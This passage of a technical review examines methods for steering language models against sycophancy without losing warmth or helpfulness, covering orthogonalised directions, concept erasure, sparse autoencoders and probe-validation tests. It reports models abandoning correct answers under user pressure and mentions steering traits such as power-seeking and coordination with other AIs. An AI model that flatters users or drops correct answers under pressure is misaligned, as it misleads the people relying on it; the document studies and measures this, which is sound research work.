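| Flattery first | (1, 0.6) | (−0.6, 1) |
| Warmth first | (1, −0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
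| Both together | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The last row shows symmetric orthogonalisation, which turns both directions by the same angle until they are perpendicular. It gives the right answer here only because the two estimates are equally contaminated and the true directions are perpendicular. If the data were balanced and the model's true directions had a cosine of 0.5, the estimates would already be correct, and the symmetric method would make them wrong by subtracting 0.27 units of warmth for each unit of flattery.

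To undo the mixture properly, one has to know how the traits co-occur:

v_A = (w_A − 0.6·w_B) / (1 − 0.6²) = (0.64, 0) / 0.64 = (1, 0)

The 0.6 in the numerator comes from counting how often the traits occur together. Projection instead subtracted 0.88 times w_B, where 0.88 comes from the angle between the estimates. If the traits' contributions add up, the corrected formula works whatever the true angle is. It is equivalent to regression on both labels, so it adds the same noise, and dividing by 0.64 corresponds to the VIF of 1.56. The divisor is zero when the traits always occur together.

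*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* changes coordinates to avoid having to choose an order. Its method describes each activation by how much of each steering vector the activation contains, changes those amounts, and converts back to the original coordinates. The scores below are the percentage of two-choice questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the answer showing the trait.

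| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Against sycophancy and towards warmth, original coordinates | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 or 43.0 |

The two figures in the last row come from adding a fixed amount to each coordinate and from setting each coordinate to a target value. By the paper's formulas, adding to one coordinate and converting back is the same as adding the original steering vector, including its contamination. So the gain from 30 to 42 presumably comes from a change in the steering strengths, not from cleaner directions. A plot of the training examples also shows hardly any that are warm without being sycophantic. Geometric methods applied later cannot fix this lack of overlap in the data.

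The coordinate change makes the order in which the traits are set irrelevant. The researchers tested strongly correlated pairs, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, and measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the setting of the other. Without the new coordinates, the average variation was 0.98 when they set the measured trait first and 0.36 when they set it last, because the later setting partly undid the earlier one. With the new coordinates, it was 0.83 in either order, which is worse than the 0.67 average of the other two figures.

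### An orthogonality penalty

Another option is to ask for right angles while fitting the directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for image classifiers, mainly with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear in the same pictures, so their directions come out similar. The researchers minimised

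loss = error of fit + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept directions, scaled to length one, so CCᵀ contains the cosine between every pair. The penalty is zero when all pairs are at right angles, and α sets its weight.

Training ordinary directions for 300 rounds made them almost perfectly orthogonal and lowered the average AUROC only slightly. AUROC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". The researchers also tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave orthogonal directions without lowering AUROC. Above that range, AUROC dropped sharply because the error of fit hardly counted. In the limit, any set of perpendicular directions would satisfy the penalty, whether or not they had anything to do with the concepts.

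AUROC is a weak check on contamination, though. Without noise, flattering replies score 1 or 0.4 along the contaminated direction (1, −0.6), and unflattering replies score 0 or −0.6. Every flattering reply scores higher than every unflattering one, so the AUROC is 1 even though the direction is contaminated.

A removal test gives better evidence. Erogullari and colleagues put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the rest, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the timestamp. They also put a white box on half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction made the classifier noticeably worse on clean pictures. When they removed the orthogonalised direction instead, the classifier did well on both clean and timestamped pictures.

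This case is well suited to making the two directions orthogonal, because the timestamp and the box are connected only by where the researchers chose to put them. Flattery and warmth may have more in common.

### What strict orthogonality costs

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steered models along the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In their main analysis, the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.55. Forcing all five directions to be orthogonal caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though they give no figure. They settled on orthogonalising only the strongly overlapping pairs, with cosines above 0.5.

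Their explanation is that some traits rely on shared meaning that a model needs to write coherently, and that removing it pushes activations outside their natural range. But they also mention that little of each trait's direction survived the procedure, so a simpler explanation may be that the projection damaged the estimates. Projecting one direction out of another at a cosine of 0.68 leaves a vector only 73% as long, with the estimation noise still in it, and each further projection can shorten it more. If the traits share meaning, every way of making them orthogonal should weaken steering, whereas a gentler procedure should do better if the estimates were damaged.

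A follow-up by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, mostly supports the second reading. They tested five ways of reducing the overlap between directions in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and compared the results with the unmodified directions. Symmetric orthogonalisation preserved 0.83 to 0.94 of each direction's signal and hardly changed the strength of steering in Llama. On a five-point scale, the gap between steering a trait up and steering it down fell from 3.1 to 2.9 for openness and rose from 3.3 to 3.7 for agreeableness.

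Sequential projection (Gram–Schmidt) produced directions whose alignment with the originals was at most 0.63 and as low as −1.00. Steering towards conscientiousness or extraversion with these directions lowered the traits by 3.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. The paper attributes this to the order of projection. But Gram–Schmidt leaves the first direction unchanged, so a value of exactly −1.00 looks more like a flipped sign, which standard software for this calculation often produces.

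The first reading also has some support, because fluency fell under all five modifications. With strict symmetric orthogonalisation, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 for replies steered towards openness, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 for those steered away from it. It isn't certain what these scores measure, because the baseline figures come from the earlier study, where the printed prompt for judging fluency contains instructions to rate the personality trait instead. This is probably a misprint, since the fluency and trait scores in that study differ considerably.

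Making the directions orthogonal also failed to give separate control of the traits. Steering Llama along the orthogonalised openness direction raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. One reason may be that the new directions were still close to the old ones. If the preserved signal is a cosine, each had turned by only 20 to 34 degrees. Another possible reason is that a single AI judge scored all five traits, and it may well rate a cheerful reply as open, agreeable and emotionally stable.

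Overlapping directions don't always cause large side effects, either. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with a nervousness vector that had a correlation of 0.60 with the carelessness vector, yet nervousness still changed more than carelessness did. The cosine between two steering vectors, high or low, is therefore a poor guide to side effects.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each trait's vector on activations already shifted by the steering for earlier traits, and the resulting vectors are close to orthogonal. Since each vector depends on the ones before it, the order of the traits could matter here as well.

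### Erasing a trait

Ablating one direction can leave other traces of a trait in the activations. Concept erasure aims for a stronger guarantee, that no linear probe can predict the trait better than by guessing. An early version, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another and repeats. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim describe it as greedy and dependent on order, in contrast to least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which needs only one step. For a trait with a yes-or-no label, LEACE replaces h with

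h′ = h − s(h)·w, where s(h) = wᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

Here w is the difference in means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The score s(h) estimates how far a reply is above or below average on the trait. Subtracting s(h) times w gives replies with and without the trait the same average activation, so no linear probe can tell them apart. Of the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

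In the example with 100 replies, applying the formula to flattery gives these results if we ignore noise. The first coordinate is flattery and the second is warmth.

| Reply | Number of replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and warm | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Flattering, not warm | 10 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Warm, not flattering | 10 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Neither | 40 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

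Flattery is now the same in every reply, but the average gap in warmth between warm replies and the rest has shrunk from 1 to 0.64 (1 − 0.6²).

The guarantee requires this. Of the 50 warm replies, 40 flatter the user, so a probe using only warmth could predict flattery with 80% accuracy. To prevent that, LEACE has to make the flattering replies colder and the others warmer. It erases everything in the dataset that linearly predicts flattery, including other traits such as warmth.

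That suits someone who wants to hide an attribute, such as a person's gender, from a classifier. A developer who wants less flattery but the same warmth would need to fit the erasure on data where the two are uncorrelated. The warmth coordinate in this example would then stay unchanged. Even then, the guarantee covers only linear probes on activations like those in the data. Later layers are nonlinear and may still recover the trait. The same limit applies to the subspaces that Vennemeyer and colleagues removed.

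### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need someone to name and label the traits, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It converts each activation h into amounts f of the directions on its learned list, which usually has many more entries than h has dimensions, and then rebuilds h:

f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the amounts to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, or latent, and the b terms are constants. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty for using many latents. A researcher then looks for latents that are active on flattering replies. If flattery and warmth have separate latents, the researcher can turn off those for flattery and leave those for warmth unchanged.

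Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show how this can fail when the list is too short. Suppose that warmth and flattery have true directions at right angles, that flattery occurs only in warm replies, and that the autoencoder has room for a single latent. Of all replies, a share p are warm without flattery and a share q are both. The latent is a unit vector at an angle θ from the warmth direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds each activation by projecting it onto that vector. The average squared length that it captures is

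p·cos²θ + q·(cos θ + sin θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2q / p

The best angle is zero only if q is zero. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, two of the cases in the paper combine into a latent along (1, 0.30), and the average error falls from 0.10 for a pure warmth latent to 0.07. With the shares reversed, the latent points along (1, 0.85). The squared error is lower when the latent rebuilds both traits imperfectly than when it rebuilds one perfectly, which the paper calls feature hedging.

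The researchers trained small autoencoders on simulated data to see when this happens:

- If the second feature was more common alongside the first but could also occur alone, the latent mixed the two when the sparsity penalty was weak. A stronger penalty prevented it.
- If the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty didn't help.
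- If the features were independent, the latent was clean.
- With two latents instead of one, the autoencoder recovered two correlated features correctly, and likewise two that avoided each other.

Adding latents creates a different problem when one feature implies another. In feature absorption, a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. For instance, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York because New York has its own latent. In the same way, a general latent for agreement could fail to activate on flattering agreement, and someone who tested it on flattery would wrongly conclude that agreement and flattery are separate.

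To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then continued training with and without 64 new latents. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents moved in the directions of the new ones, and subtracted their movement in random directions. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

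On Gemma, this measure was much higher for autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, and it stayed above zero even with 65,536. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because old and new latents both tend to lie where activations vary most. The decline with width is therefore stronger evidence of hedging than the fact that the measure stayed above zero.

The proposed fix starts from matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few latents have to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This discourages absorption, but the smallest groups are in effect very narrow autoencoders, so they hedge more. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues weight the groups' errors to make the two cancel:

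loss = Σ β_m · (error of group m)

In a simulation with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect result. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

On Gemma, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmarks. One exception was a benchmark that takes a probe trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, and tests whether removing a few latents can rid the probe of the unwanted property. Scores on this benchmark improved with higher weights, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

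### Filtering a direction through a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can also remove noise from a difference in means. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a trait. They rebuild the activations from these latents, add back the part the autoencoder could not rebuild, and compute the direction from the result.

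For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the ordinary difference in means increased the share of replies showing the desired behaviour by 16 percentage points. The filtered versions increased it by 20 to 26 points, depending on how many of the 131,072 latents they kept. The test used 50 prompts, so the best of the four filtered settings produced five more successes than the ordinary vector. Filtering a linear probe's direction helped less, with increases of 16 to 20 points, compared with 16 for the unfiltered probe.

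The filter removes noise but can leave correlated traits in place. In the example with 100 replies, a latent for warmth would differ strongly between the flattering replies and the others, so the filter would keep it. The success rate wouldn't show this, because it measures only the target behaviour.

### A test with known concepts

These methods are hard to judge on sycophancy because nobody knows the true directions. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used simpler concepts that they could control. They used a grammar to generate over 380,000 training sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By repeating some sentences, they varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and a science subject. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

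Each method's score was the average correlation between the concepts and their best-matching features. Linear probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts, but their scores began to fall once that correlation passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts, kept a steady score up to a correlation of 1. When the correlation is 1, however, a feature that mixes the two concepts can match the labels of both.

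In the autoencoders, most features predicted only one concept, though each concept was spread over about ten features. On this evidence, steering one feature should have changed little besides its own concept. To check, the researchers set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest observed activity and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. They define selectivity as

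selectivity = |change in the target| / (sum of |changes| in the values of all other concepts)

Unlike the measure that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, this one adds up all the side effects instead of taking the largest.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in the training data | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
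| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The sum covers seven to nine values, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that each changed, on average, by roughly 40% as much as the target. At the best score, 0.84, each changed by about 15% as much. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 didn't consistently lower selectivity, so correlated training data can't be the main source of these side effects.

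Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and found that the combined effect closely matched the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. In the deference example, this corresponds to an interaction k close to zero. But each feature still changed several concepts, so a lack of interaction between two features doesn't show that either one is selective.

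Both results depend on linear probes, which may be contaminated and could make effects look more additive than they are in the model's replies. The sentences were also simple, and the models were small. But steering with voice and tense features that looked separate in the activations still had side effects, even though voice and tense are far easier to define and label than sycophancy and warmth.

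## Checking a claimed separation

A researcher who claims to have separated sycophancy from some form of helpfulness can test most of the assumptions behind the claim. Scoring a direction on new questions takes little time once the researcher has saved the activations, whereas measuring side effects requires running the steered model on thousands of prompts. It makes sense to start with the faster tests, since a direction that fails them isn't worth steering with.

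### Does the direction work on new questions?

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, and the user then objected in one of four ways, such as by claiming to be an expert or to be upset. In conversations where the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%.

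Even these labels needed checking. A program that searches a reply for the right answer will mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer is Mars. Replacing it with an AI judge changed 17% of the labels for Qwen and 21% for Llama. The judge's first results were wrong too, because the code that read its verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed the error because a very small model seemed to have answered every trivia question correctly.

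To find the direction, they recorded the activation just before the model's second answer. For each question, they compared conversations where the model changed its answer with ones where it didn't, so the question's subject couldn't explain the difference. In a pilot with 52 conversations, Qwen's direction had an AUROC of 0.81.

That score came from the conversations used to compute the direction. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, about 30 times the number of conversations. With so many more numbers than conversations, a difference in means can separate the examples it was computed from, almost however they are labelled. The fair test is cross-validation, which computes the direction from some of the examples and scores it on the rest. Aamir and Bin Adil left out whole questions, because conversations about the same question share most of their text. On the pilot data, the AUROC fell to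 0.53, close to chance. The table gives the results for the full sample.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (switched / held firm) | 143 / 212 | 151 / 162 |
| AUROC on the examples used | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| AUROC on left-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| AUROC of a control direction on left-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

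The threshold shows how well the method can score by luck. To set it, the researchers shuffled the labels within each question 20 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, and took the value two standard deviations above the average shuffled score. Llama's direction scored below the threshold. Qwen's scored slightly above it, but it was the best of 28 layers, and the shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that the shuffled runs weren't also scored on their best layer. Both directions scored far below 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for going on to an ablation experiment.

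The control direction distinguished prompts with a user objection from prompts without one. Its perfect score shows that the procedure can find a direction when one exists. But this target is very easy, since an objection makes the prompt longer, and the best layers were the first and second. A subtler control would better test whether the procedure can detect a weak signal. The researchers estimate that a true AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have passed the shuffled-label test comfortably.

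This null result covers one linear direction, at one token position, in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the models have no internal representation of giving in. The signal could be nonlinear, lie in individual attention heads or appear only in larger models.

The point at which activations are read also matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues obtained nearly perfect scores in larger models, but they read activations at the end of a reply that had already agreed or disagreed. Predicting whether the model will agree before it writes the reply is harder, and a direction that is excellent at recognising agreement could still be useless for predicting it.

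Small samples can also mislead in the behavioural results. In the pilot, Qwen dropped a correct answer without giving another in five conversations, and in all five the user had said that everyone they had asked disagreed. This never happened in the 72 conversations with other objections (p < 0.001 for the difference). In the larger sample, only two of nine such cases involved that objection.

### Does it control behaviour?

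Aamir and Bin Adil searched the residual stream, which may be the wrong place. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares probes trained on the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLPs (blocks that process each token position separately) in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each probe was trained to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer from ones in which it kept it.

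In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe was 97.3% accurate. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, had accurate probes. The examples included the model's second answer, which might begin with an apology when it is sycophantic, so some of this accuracy may come from the wording.

Someone choosing where to steer by accuracy alone would choose the residual stream. The table shows how often each model still abandoned a correct answer when the researchers steered against the probe directions.

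| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in the MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction in the MLPs | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

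Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. In Llama, steering along the residual-stream and MLP directions had about as much effect as steering along random directions. Without that comparison, a researcher might have credited the probe with an effect that any steering of similar size would produce.

The result for Gemma is weaker than it looks. The published percentages fit a test of 164 questions, of which each model initially answered about 85 to 90 correctly. If those counts are right, steering changed Gemma's failures from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama's failures would have fallen from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, which is much harder to explain by chance.

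The advantage was less consistent on other benchmarks. On MMLU, steering Llama's heads reduced the rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, but telling the model to stay truthful reduced it to 58.3%.

Steering might also have stopped the models from correcting their mistakes. The published accuracies before and after the challenge allow a rough check. Gemma corrected a wrong answer on about 11% of all questions without steering and about 18% with it. For Llama, the figures are 12% and 11%. Steering therefore doesn't seem to have worked by making the models stick to whatever they first answered. But the user only expressed doubt, so the test doesn't show whether the steered models would accept a correct answer from the user.

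### Does it act through the intended route?

An intervention can produce the right change in behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a tiny network. Given an input x, its three hidden units take the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The information passes only through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains x, but it has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero.

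Now patch along a single direction. This replaces the part of h that lies along a unit vector v with the corresponding part from another input, h′:

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out h₃. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, then h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5), and the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the original input with the other one. The patch took the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and moved part of it into h₂, which does.

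Patching a direction might stop a model from flattering people by activating a route to criticism that the model doesn't normally use. A researcher who searched for a direction with this effect could then wrongly conclude that it is where the model represents flattery.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that, when patched, most weakened the model's preference for the right name. Patching that direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all.

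The explanation lies in how the layer passes on its results. It compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect fell to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

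Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that representations are often spread over many units, and that nothing requires the natural variation in activations to avoid the disconnected dimensions. They also apply the test to h₃, the unit in the tiny network that carries the information, and calculate that it keeps only 20% of its effect.

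That figure depends on how long the direction is after its disconnected part is removed. Removing that part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real one. Restoring both to length one, as the patching formula requires, preserves their full effect, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. Either way, the test can't distinguish them in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right about the example.

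Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can swap the roles of the two directions. They consider the distinction meaningful in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

The two groups also disagree about whether the direction in GPT-2 had a large enough effect to need explaining. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it can't reverse the answer alone. It would be sensible to report both measures for a proposed sycophancy direction, along with the effect of patching the whole component.

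### Did the target change completely, and only the target?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured what interventions do to a model's representations. They used BERT, an older language model, and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks] the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was whether the nearer noun, "keys", is singular or plural, which shouldn't affect the verb.

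After each intervention, separate "validation" probes predict both properties from the altered activations. The scores depend on the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, this distance is the difference in the probability of one of them.

completeness = 1 − distance between the target's new reading and the intended one

selectivity = 1 − (change in the other property's reading) / (largest possible change)

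reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Selectivity here is based on probe readings, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues used ratios of behavioural changes. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. For instance, an intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete. When an intervention is meant to remove a property, the intended reading is 50% for each value, and the distance from that reading is doubled so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

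| Method (final layer) | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The table shows each method at the strength setting that gave it the highest reliability. Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. No method was reliable in every layer, and the nonlinear methods did better than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9.

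The removal methods may have scored low on completeness partly because of a flaw in the test. An English subject is normally singular or plural, so no ordinary sentence produces an activation for "neither", and the validation probes were never trained on one. But many replies contain no flattery. A researcher could therefore move activations to their usual value for those replies, which the probes' training data would have included.

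Each validation probe has to detect only the trait it is meant to measure. If a warmth probe also partly detected flattery, it would show a loss of warmth whenever an intervention removed flattery, even if the warmth was still there. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on separate sentences, chosen so that the two properties were uncorrelated.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) improves on these scores with a method that achieved perfect completeness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and another older method on all but one set of tests. The trade-off is therefore more severe for some methods than for others, though nobody has yet shown that such results carry over from grammar to sycophancy.

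### What else changes?

Probes can only detect side effects on properties that someone has labelled, and a change in activations need not change the replies. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, instead measured how steering for one purpose changes a model's behaviour on tests of other things. They define

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers every test outside the target. This is entanglement under intervention. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives more weight to large changes. If steering changes one of four tests by 8 points and leaves the others alone, the score is √(64/4) = 4, the same as if all four had changed by 4 points.

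The researchers tried five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models.

| Tests affected | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Truthfulness and faithful rewording | 3.1 | 3.1 |
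| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed most of the side effects. The intended improvements were also modest. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and steering against hallucination barely affected some kinds of hallucination in two of the three models. Steering that suppressed refusals had larger side effects, especially on social behaviours.

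The score doesn't distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones, so Siu and colleagues also split it into those two parts. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total across all their experiments. The share was lower for social behaviours, at 62% when they steered against hallucination and 67% when they steered against bias, so some of the entanglement measured there was improvement.

The sycophancy test has only 110 prompts, so a change of 4 points is four or five replies. GPT-4o judges whether each reply is even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views. The researchers say they would read results from this group of tests as trends rather than precise measurements. Random variation also raises the entanglement score, since squared changes can't be negative. Steering with random vectors would show how much entanglement to expect from any disturbance of the same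 size.

Siu and colleagues measured sycophancy only as a side effect and never steered against it. Their approach would work for that if the tests included agreement with true claims. Each test's result would still have to be reported separately, because an average over 18 datasets could hide a serious loss of that agreement.

They also tested ways to limit side effects. By default, they rejected settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this filter often more than doubled entanglement when they steered against hallucination. Conditional steering, another method, intervenes only if a prompt's activations resemble those of the target prompts. It worked fairly well for hallucination, but for bias it intervened too often because the target prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. Sycophancy could be harder still, because sparing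 genuine agreement would require detecting when the user is wrong, which is much of the original problem.

### Sceptical roles and users who are right

Kelkar and colleagues steered models towards roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Their study comes closest to testing whether an intervention can reduce sycophancy while sparing a form of helpfulness. They measured sycophancy with philosophical questions that have two possible answers, one of which matches the user's view. Their main measure is how strongly the model prefers the matching answer, calculated as the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that determine their probabilities). The averages of 68% for Gemma and 98% for Qwen use this measure. They also report how often the model chose the matching answer, and those results differ from the logit results.

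| Steering vector | Gemma: logit difference | Gemma: matching answers (points) | Qwen: logit difference | Qwen: matching answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |

Measured by the models' answers, the three role vectors averaged 103% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma but only 62% in Qwen. The Judge vector considerably weakened Qwen's preference but did not often reverse it. It lowered the rate by 4.4 points, which is no more than random vectors could. Those lowered it by an average of 1.6 points when added and 5.3 when subtracted, and the sign of a random vector is arbitrary.

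Something other than scepticism may have reduced sycophancy. Steering Qwen away from a role called Contrarian changed the logit difference by −2.27, the same amount as steering it towards Devil's Advocate. Kelkar and colleagues left Contrarian out of their main comparison, partly because its best direction differed between the two models, and report it in an appendix.

The revised paper by Kelkar and colleagues drops a claim from an earlier abstract that the sceptical roles, unlike the purpose-built vector, preserved accuracy when the user was right. The claim was based on a keyword search, which gave the Judge vector 14 out of 16 on a set of factual claims and the purpose-built vector 9. The search had counted a reply agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. The claim was dropped because an AI reviewer later gave both vectors and the unsteered model full marks. Devil's Advocate scored 13, with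 three replies that the reviewer couldn't settle.

The reviewer knew which vector had produced each reply and checked only whether the correct fact was visible. A reply could therefore pass even if it also appeared to agree with a user's false premise. Of the 144 saved replies, 99 had reached the 500-character limit, so the reviewer may not have seen how they ended.

The reduction in sycophancy and the accuracy result also come from different tasks. The first was measured on philosophical opinions, and the second on simple facts, using only Qwen. Using the agreement grid for both would show whether the same vector, at the same strength, reduces agreement with false claims and preserves agreement with true ones.

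Such a test would need many more items. At the 95% confidence level, eight successes in a row on true claims are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 true claims without a failure.
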